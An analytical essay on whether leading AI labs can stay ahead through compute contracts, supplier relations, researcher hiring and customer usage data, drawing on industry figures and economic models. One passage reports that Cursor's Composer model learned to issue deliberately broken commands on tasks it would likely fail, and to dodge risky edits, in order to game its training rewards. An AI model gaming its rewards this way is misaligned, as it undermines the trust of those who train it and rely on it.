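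Leading labs also don't yet have most of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of it at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest went to uses such as recommending videos, running open models and serving smaller AI companies. The leaders can therefore still grow by outbidding users who aren't trying to build frontier models.

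That room to grow won't last if current trends continue. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their use each year while the total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80 percent within five. By then, neither lab could keep growing at that pace without taking compute the other wanted, so a supplier's preference for one lab would matter far more than it does today.

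### Why suppliers want several strong labs

A supplier usually does better with several strong customers than with one. In a hypothetical example, a chip maker sells $50 billion of chips a year to each of two labs. One lab then drives out the other, takes over most of its business, and needs chips that would cost $80 billion a year at the old price. As the only big buyer left, it demands and gets a 10 percent discount. The chip maker's annual sales fall from $100 billion to $72 billion, and they all depend on one company.

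Several chip and cloud suppliers do business with both OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft, two of OpenAI's main backers, pledged $15 billion to Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Azure. According to Mint, Anthropic also agreed for the first time to train its models on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia gained a customer that had depended on Google's and Amazon's chips. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) notes that the deal strengthens Microsoft whichever lab pulls ahead. Amazon, long Anthropic's main cloud supplier, has since become both a supplier to OpenAI and a large investor in it. AMD sells to both labs.

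But suppliers can support a second or third lab without helping a tenth. Nobody has offered a small lab anything like the Amazon deal, and a chip maker needs only a few strong buyers to avoid depending on one. Suppliers therefore have a reason to keep one lab from dominating, but their interest in competition is compatible with the market of three or four labs that Amodei expects. They may even make such a market harder to enter, because they most want the labs they already own shares in to succeed.

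### When the supplier is also a rival

Google and SpaceX both sell compute to Anthropic while building models that compete with Claude. Google could try to hold Anthropic back by refusing to sell, but Anthropic might then buy from Amazon or Microsoft, and Google would have lost the revenue without slowing Anthropic down. A refusal does serious damage only when no other supplier has spare capacity. Suppliers that compete with a lab therefore have the most power over it during a shortage, which is also when they can charge the most for compute.

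When a supplier rents a chip to a rival lab, its own researchers can't use that chip. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that Google DeepMind used slightly less than half of Google's share. About half of Google's total went to its cloud business, which also serves businesses that use Google's own models. Epoch AI isn't sure that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, even though Google owned several times as much as OpenAI rented.

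SpaceX's AI division, xAI, rented Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. xAI's total at the end of 2025 was equal to perhaps 600,000 or 700,000 H100s. It was also expanding a second site, so it was partly trading older capacity for cash. Still, few labs that expected an advantage in compute to grow into an unbeatable lead would rent so much of it to a stronger competitor.

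A supplier that builds its own models could end up with the durable advantage, and Google has the best claim. It designs its own chips, earns money when its rivals grow, and can move capacity to its own lab as contracts expire. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the interests of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it would suffer if they cut off its compute or raised the price. One venture capital executive told Observer that "the biggest guaranteed winners are the infrastructure layer". Nvidia is also reportedly developing open models that would compete with Anthropic's, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*.

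However, the contracts bind suppliers too. Google has agreed to serve Anthropic until 2033, and neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults. SpaceX is the exception, because from early next year either it or Anthropic can end their deal with 90 days' notice. At full delivery the deal will cost Anthropic about $37 billion a year, close to Anthropic's total annualised compute spending in the third quarter, so a sudden exit by SpaceX could be very disruptive.

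Anthropic has tried to protect itself by running its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), it also plans to lease chips directly and hire outside companies to provide the buildings and power. Infrastructure is expensive even for successful companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now invest more than their operations bring in, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). A supplier can also profit greatly from AI without having the best model, as Nvidia has, so its profits alone don't show that its own lab will lead.

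Regulators have looked at these partnerships but done little to change them. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies received equity, shares of revenue and some consultation and control rights, and that the labs had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. They warned that such deals could affect other developers' access to compute, make it harder for labs to switch suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. They didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two months later, Britain's competition regulator decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell outside its merger rules, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it.

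Switching suppliers has become less of a concern for the two largest labs, which now buy from nearly every big supplier. Access probably matters more for smaller developers. A cloud company that serves several rival labs may also know more about the industry's plans than any lab does.

### When a long commitment becomes a burden

A contract that secures compute during a shortage can ruin a lab if demand falls. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. That is about one and a half times the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Payments grow as capacity arrives and Anthropic's revenue has been growing very quickly, so the estimate doesn't imply bankruptcy, but the company is relying on more growth to cover the deals.

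Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second. If it kept growing at 47 percent a quarter, it would total about $200 billion over the next four quarters, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). At 10 percent a quarter, the total would be only about $87 billion, of which Anthropic would already owe $70 billion for compute and infrastructure. Its savings could cover a bad year or two. The SpaceX deal is a risk, but Anthropic could cancel it to reduce its costs.

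Amodei has called compute Anthropic's biggest business dilemma and warned that buying too much could overstretch its finances, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026). At OpenAI, Friar privately told colleagues she worried the company might be unable to pay for future contracts if revenue grew too slowly.

A long contract can also commit a lab to old hardware. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a follower that bought chips three years after the leader would get about 2.2 times as much compute for its money. The shortage has hidden this effect by making even old chips expensive to rent. If supply caught up with demand, the leader would still have to pay the prices it agreed to during the shortage, while a follower that couldn't get chips in 2026 could buy better ones for less.

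## Whether researchers gather at the leading lab

Researchers can usually leave a lab within weeks, while a contract can bind a chip supplier for ten years. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, a 2025 essay from Sequoia Capital, an investor in OpenAI, notes that athletes often have long contracts, whereas AI labs can poach each other's staff at any time. If the best researchers prefer to work at the leading lab, its lead helps it get further ahead, but any who leave help its rivals catch up by taking what they have learned with them.

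### Why a lead attracts people

Top researchers care about compute, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach, as well as money, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). If the leading lab has 1.5 times its rival's compute and the same number of researchers, each of its researchers can run 1.5 times as many experiments. But new recruits share the same chips, so once the leader also has 1.5 times as many researchers, each gets no more compute than they would at the rival. The leader's compute therefore becomes less attractive as more researchers join, unless the lab adds compute faster than staff.

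Shares attract recruits who expect a lab's value to rise. Anthropic's valuation rose about fourfold between January 2026 and its listing in November, so $1 million of its shares would have grown to roughly $4 million, ignoring dilution. But another fourfold rise would value the company at $6 trillion, and a recruit who wants that kind of gain may do better at a small lab. Shares in a highly valued lab attract only people who expect it to do even better than investors already assume.

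The most direct evidence that people leave a lab because it is behind comes from Google DeepMind. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), five current and former employees blame recent departures partly on frustration over Google's position in the AI race. They also mention low morale, large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before either company goes public.

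Five people are a small sample, and DeepMind had also changed in ways mostly unrelated to its rank. It moved from open-ended science towards products, and in 2025 it began delaying some sensitive papers by six months. Secrecy may protect a lab's methods but deter researchers who want to publish.

Trust in a lab's purpose can attract people whether or not the lab is ahead. Amodei said in March that only two Anthropic employees had gone directly to Meta, despite offers of $100 million, according to Exame's *CEO da Anthropic diz que funcionários permanecem na empresa por 'missão'* (2026). He credited the company's mission, and refused to raise pay in response to the offers because he thought it would be unfair to other staff. But the people who stayed also held shares that were rising quickly in value, so it is hard to tell how much the mission mattered.

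Leading American labs also pay junior staff well. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It says American pay is about twice as high even after adjusting for purchasing power, but its dollar figures for DeepSeek appear to be converted at market exchange rates. Prices are generally lower in China, so the real difference is probably smaller. Chinese labs also mostly recruit from a different group of people (Fortune, 2026), which limits how much talent an American leader can take from them.

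### Which labs are gaining staff

The investment firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the people it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78 percent and OpenAI 67 percent. If the eight-to-one figure is a simple count of moves, the labs' sizes explain part of it. If engineers at two labs were equally likely to move to the other, a lab with four times as many engineers would lose four for every one it gained.

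Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. The table compares its results, as reported by Nolan, with SignalFire's later 2025 figures for engineers, as reported by OODA Loop.

| Lab | Hires per departure (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
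|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.68 | 22 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 2.18 | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 2.07 | 3 | Not given |
| Google (Zeki: DeepMind only) | 1.17 | About 2 | 27% |

Zeki's ratio for DeepMind is from the third quarter of 2026, and its other ratios are for 2025. The two companies rank the labs in the same order, but their ratios for Anthropic differ widely. Anthropic's headcount grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Don’t apply to Anthropic if you’re only ‘technically talented’*. With that growth, about 2,600 people would have left at 2.68 hires per departure, compared with about 200 at 22 hires per departure.

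Zeki's ratio fits much better with Anthropic's prospectus. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei reveals four types of people*, the prospectus reports "regrettable" attrition of about 1 percent in the year to September, which counts only leavers Anthropic wanted to keep. All seven founders and more than three-quarters of the first 100 employees are still there.

These ratios make fast-growing labs look better at keeping staff than they are. Zeki's ratios and growth rates together imply that, for every 100 people at the start of a year, Anthropic would hire about 159 and lose 7, while OpenAI would hire about 118 and lose 21. OpenAI would therefore lose people at about three times Anthropic's rate, although the ratios in the table differ almost fourfold. The comparison is rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022.

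Anthropic was also the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind over the past year, with 25 percent of them going there, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. In June, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. In August, Google's long-time chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to found a startup. On the same day, Hassabis said he would give up day-to-day control of DeepMind and become its chairman.

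DeepMind seems to be gaining specialists in language models and multimodal systems. Nolan describes a net loss because these specialists made up 19.2 percent of leavers but only 15.6 percent of joiners, but DeepMind hires about two people for each one who leaves. At that rate, 100 departures would include about 19 of these specialists, and the 200 arrivals would include about 31. DeepMind may well be losing its most experienced people, though.

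Staff who leave a trailing lab don't necessarily join the leading one. The Information reports that more than 50 people recently left SpaceX's AI division, and that Meta and the startup Thinking Machines Lab hired some of them.

### A smaller lab that drew people from richer ones

Anthropic was attracting engineers from OpenAI and Google before it led on most measures. In 2025 it still trailed OpenAI in revenue, compute and valuation. If researchers followed only money and size, they should have been moving the other way. Some may have been following Anthropic's narrower lead in coding agents, but the order of events suggests that good recruits helped produce its broader lead, which later attracted more of them.

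In early 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked Anthropic first of five labs for talent and last for both compute and data. It gave extra weight to talent and to the use of AI in research, and so forecast that Anthropic would have the best AI at the end of the year. This autumn, thezvi judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic again had the best model available. The forecast looks right so far, but Anthropic has also bought enormous amounts of compute this year, so its lead isn't due to its staff alone.

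### What Meta's hiring campaign bought

Meta is the clearest case of a trailing lab trying to buy talent. After its Llama 4 model fell behind its rivals' models, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg overhauled the AI team in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026). Newsmax's *Meta Unveils Superintelligence's 1st AI Model* (2026) reports that Meta hired Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, through a $14.3 billion deal and offered some engineers hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta recruited more than 50 specialists from leading AI organisations and then froze hiring, according to tportal's *Meta predstavila svoj dosad 'najmoćniji AI model'*.

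Two of Meta's recruits returned to OpenAI after less than a month, according to The Decoder (2025). At least eight people left the new division within two months of its announcement, though TipRanks reports that most of them were Meta veterans. Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid recruits, stayed about 11 months. He delayed leaving until Meta had launched its new family of models and its AI assistant in September 2026, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026).

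The campaign nevertheless seems to have worked fairly well. The new team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. In October, its Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That was two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of both GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

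thezvi was more sceptical, and thought Muse Wonder was almost certainly no match for Opus 5.5 in practice. Meta has also done well with cheaper models. Its small Muse Ember matches Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

Meta got from well behind the frontier to somewhere near it in about 16 months, but it did not take the lead. It is hard to say how much the recruits contributed. tportal puts Meta's investment at about $72 billion in 2025 and up to $135 billion in 2026. Even if 50 recruits had each received $200 million, the total would have been $10 billion, probably spread over several years.

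Exceptional researchers cost little compared with the compute they use, and a rich follower can afford to bid for them. This makes it harder for a leader to stay ahead through talent alone, though a follower short of both money and staff benefits less.

### What leavers take with them

Seven people who had left OpenAI, a leading lab, founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, Dario Amodei, had been a vice-president of research there. More recent founders have had a harder time.

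Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, took about 20 former OpenAI employees to Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*. By August 2026, four of its co-founders, including Tulloch, had left within a year. Another of the four, Lilian Weng, reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve AI. People with frontier experience can still raise a lot of money, but they can't easily keep a team together while larger labs bid for its members.

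A stock market listing makes it easier for employees to sell their shares, and some may then feel rich enough to leave. Anthropic's listing created hundreds of millionaires, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies*. The listing was only on 19 November, so any wave of departures is probably still to come. The 1 percent attrition figure covers the year to September, when the prospect of a listing gave staff an unusually good reason to stay.

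Even a lab with few departures may struggle to keep a secret. Suppose that 30 of a lab's 3,000 employees leave in a year, and that one in twenty employees knows a particular method. The chance that at least one leaver knows it is about 79 percent. Leavers may keep quiet, and may have a legal duty to. But information can also leak before anyone changes jobs. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates.

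New hires can also bring knowledge to the leader. Epoch AI notes that researchers move both from labs with a lot of compute to labs with less, such as from OpenAI to France's Mistral AI, and in the other direction. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's staff in September had joined since the end of 2024, and many presumably brought useful experience from elsewhere. If a leader hires 22 researchers for every one it loses, it may well learn more from these moves than its rivals do.

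Amodei tries to spread responsible practices through recruitment by asking new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done this, other companies "become much more interested" in that practice, he wrote on 30 November, according to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. If he is right, Anthropic gradually loses one of its advantages in hiring, because rivals copy the practices that attracted people.

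The only evidence for this effect is Amodei's own account. Anthropic could also lose the advantage by disappointing people. In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine Anthropic actions that he thought had undermined its safety commitments.

### Whether concentration raises output or only moves it

A leading lab can widen its lead by hiring a rival's staff, even if the two labs together achieve no more than before. Suppose the labs have equal compute and 100 researchers each, and the pace of research is proportional to the number of researchers to the power 0.4. If 20 people move from the follower to the leader, the leader speeds up by about 8 percent and the follower slows by about 9 percent. Their combined output falls slightly, but the leader does in a year what takes the follower 14 months.

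Gathering researchers in one lab raises their total output if they make one another more productive. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) found that when eminent life scientists died unexpectedly, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. However, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that outsiders published more in a star's field after the star's death. This result fits Merton's guess that senior colleagues overshadow gifted juniors. A lab that hires many stars could gain from their influence on colleagues but lose some of the ideas that people would have pursued without them.

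Stars may also do worse when they move. In *Can They Take It with Them?*, Boris Groysberg and colleagues (2008) followed top-ranked financial analysts who changed employers. On average, the analysts' performance dropped and stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was largest for those who moved alone or to a weaker firm, while those who moved to a stronger firm had no significant drop.

If the same is true of AI researchers, a leading lab gets more from a given recruit than a trailing lab would, and hiring a team works better than hiring one person. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues followed him to Anthropic, so the company may have gained part of a team that had already worked together.

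The law affects how quickly people move. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a rival for a time. Britain, where DeepMind is based, allows reasonable ones. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found that inventors in Michigan changed jobs less often after the state made such clauses enforceable in 1985, apparently by accident. The effect was stronger for inventors with narrow technical specialities.

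Many AI researchers have such specialities, so California's rule probably spreads labs' methods faster. But it also lets a popular leading lab recruit from its rivals without delay, so it helps trailing labs only if enough people want to join them.

### Whether research agents make people matter less

The value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at customer prices, passed its payroll in April 2026. Payroll here excludes share awards, which are probably a large part of researchers' pay, but including them might not have changed the date by much. Figures in Business Standard imply that the value of internal use doubled about once a month from January to September, so even if share awards made total pay four times the payroll, internal use would have passed it in June. A bigger problem is that customer prices measure what Anthropic could have charged for the agents' work, which may differ a lot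 from how much the work helped.

Researchers may now matter less to a lab's position. If agents can do most research, a follower that can't attract enough researchers can run more agents instead, and the competition for staff becomes part of the competition for compute. Some researchers told Axios they worry that their expertise may command high pay only for a limited time, which gives them a reason to take the best offer now. Automation could therefore make researchers change labs more often for a few years, before their moves become less important.

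On the other reading, the few people who direct the agents matter more. Suppose a researcher decides how agents use $1 billion of compute a year. If the researcher's good judgement makes that compute 10 percent more productive, the judgement is worth about $100 million a year. At a lab where the same person directs $10 million of compute, it is worth only $1 million. The lab with more compute can then pay the researcher far more, so its lead in compute helps it attract talent. Its lead also becomes more fragile, because it depends on a small group of people who could leave.

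Anthropic's hiring so far is some evidence against the first reading. The company kept hiring quickly while its use of agents rose sharply, and Zeki's figures suggest that research and engineering jobs grew quickly too. Anthropic says its engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work. But a lab with such fast-growing revenue might hire many people even if each mattered less than before, so pay would be a better guide. If labs offer ever more for the best researchers while hiring fewer juniors, the second reading is probably right. If agents are replacing senior judgement as well, the largest offers should start to shrink.

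## Whether customers' use improves the leader's models

Besides revenue, customers may give a leading lab information about what people want from its models and where the models fail. INET's *Neural Network Effects* describes a feedback loop in which better models attract more users, whose data improves the models further. But popular labs may also have better models for reasons unrelated to data.

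### Three kinds of feedback from use

With *learning across users*, a lab trains on many customers' sessions and the model gets better for everyone. If a coding agent makes the same kind of mistake for thousands of developers and they undo it, training on those sessions can prevent it for people who have never run into it.

With *learning about one user*, the product adapts to a single customer, for example by storing how a company likes its code laid out, but the model doesn't improve for anyone else. The customer then has a reason to stay, because a rival's product would have to learn the same preferences again.

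Customers' use can help a lab improve its models even if the lab deletes every conversation, because the revenue pays for compute. At Anthropic's ratio of compute spending to sales in the second quarter of 2026, another $1 billion of sales would have paid for about 9 percent more compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, that would make research about 4 percent faster. The fact that popular labs have good models is therefore weak evidence that they learn much from their users.

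### Hagiu and Wright's model

The economists Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, examine when customer data protects a leader. In their model, two firms compete for the same customers in one period after another. To a customer, each firm's product is worth

s + f(N)

where s is its quality without customer data, N is the number of periods in which the firm has sold so far, and f is its learning curve. All customers have the same tastes, so one firm wins all of them in each period. Either firm may sell below cost to get data that will make its product more valuable later.

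To find the winner, imagine that each firm wins every customer from now on. The average value that learning adds to its product is then

L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …]

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that firms put on the next period compared with this one. The firm with the larger s + L wins now. Hagiu and Wright show that it also wins every later period, more easily each time, because it keeps learning and its rival doesn't.

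So data compounds in the model, but the firm with the most data doesn't always benefit. In the invented examples below, the leader has sold for five periods and the follower for one, and δ is 0.9.

| Learning curve | Value learned so far (leader, follower) | How much better the follower's product must be without data |
|---|---|---|
| Steady: one point per period, up to 10 | 5 and 1 | 2.2 points |
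| Flattening: each period adds half of what remains, up to 10 | 9.7 and 5 | 0.9 points |
| Steady, but the follower learns 1.5 times as much from the same data | 5 and 1.5 | It can be 1.1 points worse and still win |

The leader is further ahead today with the flattening curve than with the steady one, but its position is weaker because the follower will soon learn most of what there is to learn. In the last example, the follower has less data but a better algorithm. It expects to gain more from each customer, so it can afford to charge less until it catches up.

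The same condition decides which firm wins a customer when firms learn only about each customer individually. But the winner earns less, because the customer foresees that leaving will get harder and demands a better price now. In *Is knowledge power?*, an article for a general audience, Hagiu and Wright write that learning about existing customers doesn't help a firm win new ones. They think a firm is best protected when it learns both about each customer and across customers. A customer who expects to get attached to one product will want the one that most other people choose, since it will improve the most. Their working paper suggests that Google probably benefits in this way, even though its search engine is free and anyone can switch.

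The basic model leaves out copying and assumes that data never goes out of date. *Is knowledge power?* gives copying, outdated data and cheap substitutes for the data as reasons why a data advantage may not last. All three seem to matter for AI labs, whose rivals can train on their models' outputs.

### Diminishing returns to data

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) used Amazon's sales records in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* to measure how forecasts improve with more data. They tested separately the effects of having more products and of having a longer sales history for each product. In theory, the part of the error that depends on the amount of data should shrink with the square root of that amount, so going from 25 weeks of sales to 100 would halve it, and halving it again would take 400 weeks. In practice, a longer history improved the forecasts, but adding products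 made almost no difference.

Adding products is loosely like adding customers, and a longer history is like knowing one customer better. By that analogy, a lab would learn less from having many users than from a long relationship with each one. But the analogy is weak, because a coding mistake that one developer corrects may be much the same as one that another developer is about to see.

Evidence from search engines supports the loop more strongly. According to Hagiu and Wright's summary, Schaefer and colleagues (2018) found that results improve with more data on earlier searches and that personalised information is particularly valuable. Extra data may stay useful partly because a small search engine hardly ever receives unusual searches.

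Small gains in accuracy can also make a large difference. Suppose the square-root rule applies to mistakes that user feedback can fix, and the model of a lab with 100 million users still makes such a mistake in 1 percent of steps. The model of a lab with 1.2 billion users would make one in about 0.29 percent of steps. Few people would notice the difference in a short chat. But an agent that must get 100 steps in a row right would succeed about 37 percent of the time with the first model and 75 percent with the second. Diminishing returns to data may therefore matter less as people give agents longer tasks.

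### Training on real coding sessions

The most direct evidence about language models comes from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor uses reinforcement learning to train its own model, Composer, on users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, and updates the model. It releases the new version if it passes the company's tests. Each cycle takes about five hours.

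Cursor measured the benefit by comparing versions of its agent on live users. The agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. These gains are modest, and Cursor was reporting on its own method, but they show learning across users in a working product.

Having many users also helps with this method, because the signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch. If a tool with a tenth of the users took ten times as long to fill a batch, it would release an update about every two days. That delay would be a serious handicap if each update helped as much as the one before, but a small one if later updates helped much less.

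A large archive of old sessions is less useful for this kind of training. Jackson and colleagues try to use data only from the version of the model that they are updating, because older data makes it easier to push a behaviour too far. A follower with plenty of current users therefore doesn't need to match all the data the leader has collected over the years.

Learning from users can also go wrong. Cursor's Composer model learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded cases with broken commands instead of penalising them. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor caught both problems and changed the rewards. A lab with more users but worse monitoring could easily train faults like these into its models faster.

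Composer 2.5, a later version built on an open-weight model, scored 63.2 percent on Cursor's own benchmark, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. At their highest settings, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.8 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 64.3 percent. A company with plenty of usage data could apparently come close to the frontier in one field without training its own model from scratch. But Cursor designed the benchmark to resemble its users' requests, so it probably favours a model trained on those requests.

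### What SpaceX gained from Cursor's data

SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). A follower with enough money can evidently buy a large store of usage data. The price also covered Cursor's staff, product and customers, so it doesn't measure the value of the data alone.

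The two companies had already been training models together. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which recorded how developers work and how agents interact with software. Grok's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 38 for Grok 4.3 to 56 for Grok 4.5 and 61 for Grok 4.6. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one or two points behind Anthropic's best models.

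The data may not explain the improvement, because several other things changed at the same time. Aixploria's *Grok V9-Medium* describes a new Grok model, also trained on Cursor data, that was three times as large as the one then in use. Cursor's engineers brought experience as well as data, and they used agents to build new training environments. Meta, which hadn't bought Cursor, also closed much of its gap with the leaders that summer, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

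If coding sessions were the main cause, Grok should have become especially strong at coding. The scores in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* don't fit that prediction very well.

| Test | Grok 4.7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (CursorBench) | 46.3% | 51.8% | 41.7% |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 71.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| Long tasks in a terminal | 37.6% | 57.9% | 37.3% |
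| Electrical engineering | 64.0% | 56.4% | 39.4% |
| Legal work | 19.6% | 6.7% | 2.5% |

Grok's biggest advantages are in electrical engineering and legal work, which developers who use Cursor presumably do little of. Coding sessions might teach a model general habits, such as checking its work, that also help in other fields. Anthropic and OpenAI have popular coding agents too, so Cursor's data may only have brought Grok closer to what they already had. Grok 4.7 used a larger base model and longer training than its predecessor, so its scores don't show how much effect the data had.

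Cursor's August 2026 announcement of the sale emphasises access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". Cursor had a lot of usage data but wanted more compute, while SpaceX had the compute and used Cursor's data. This suggests that usage data does little for a lab that lacks the compute to train on it.

### Substitutes for a large user base

A follower may not need its own customers to get realistic training data. *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025) describes how developers ran early versions of their coding model inside existing tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, to record realistic sessions. Labs can also build artificial training environments or pay other companies to build them. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified a problem and how to check the solution, and large groups of agents then built and tested the environment. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have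 taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

The person giving the instructions is harder to imitate. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used real coding sessions to create simulated users for training. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) simulated users for evaluation, with a system that replays recorded sessions with new agents. Across 89 sessions, its simulated replies resembled real users' replies more closely than those of other methods did. So a few recorded sessions can be fairly useful, at least for testing an agent.

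Jackson and colleagues argue that any simulated user introduces errors, which training on real users avoids. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title. If they are right, a follower can use simulated users to replace only part of the user base it lacks.

A small share of real data may be enough to keep a model accurate when the rest of its training data comes from earlier models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses models that train repeatedly on such a mixture. In the simplest case, each new model exactly reproduces the mixture in its training set. If a tenth of the mixture is real, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so about 35 percent is left after ten rounds. With no real data, the error never shrinks. The calculation assumes unlimited data of both kinds, so it doesn't show how few customers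 a lab could manage with. But it suggests that a steady supply of data from real use matters more to a follower than having as much as the leader.

### Data that a lab can't use

A lab cannot train on much of its most valuable usage data. Business contracts commonly bar it from training on a customer's data without permission, since few companies want their code or plans to improve a model that their competitors also use. Many consumers can opt out, and privacy laws limit what a lab may keep and reuse.

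The lab with the most use may therefore not have the most usable data. Suppose the leader handles two units of work and the follower one, but contracts bar training on 75 percent of the leader's work and only 25 percent of the follower's. The leader can then train on 0.5 units and the follower on 0.75. A lab that sells mainly to businesses may gain a lot of revenue from its lead but little training data.

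Customer contracts don't restrict what a lab learns from its own staff's use of its models, however. Anthropic's employees use Claude heavily for AI research, the kind of work that matters most for research agents. A lab with better agents may get more data from this use because its researchers delegate more of their work to the agents.

Privacy rules could also protect a leader if they make it harder for newcomers to get data. INET suggests requiring companies to share training data, but Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, warn that such rules can hurt customers. In their model, a follower that expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to cut its prices to win customers.

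### Customers who can leave or use several models

Two customers brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and many large clients had no long-term contract, according to Business Today's report on the company's prospectus. The two customers paid about $1.1 billion of a total of nearly $4.6 billion. Losing either would have hurt Anthropic, although its sales have grown so much since then that the 2025 share may no longer describe the company. Still, large customers who can leave at short notice don't seem to be locked in by what Claude has learned about them.

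Customers who use several models give data to several labs. Suppose the leader has 80 percent of customers and the follower has 20 percent. If each customer uses only one lab, the leader sees four times as much work as the follower. If every customer sends a quarter of its work to the other lab, the leader sees 65 percent of the work and the follower 35 percent, so the leader sees less than twice as much.

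Kim and colleagues found some evidence that people would switch models more if they could compare them easily. When 16 people replayed their own coding sessions with different models, 14 changed their ranking of the models. The best model also depended on how users specified their requirements and developed them as they worked. Some current loyalty may therefore come from habit, and different customers may have good reason to choose different labs.

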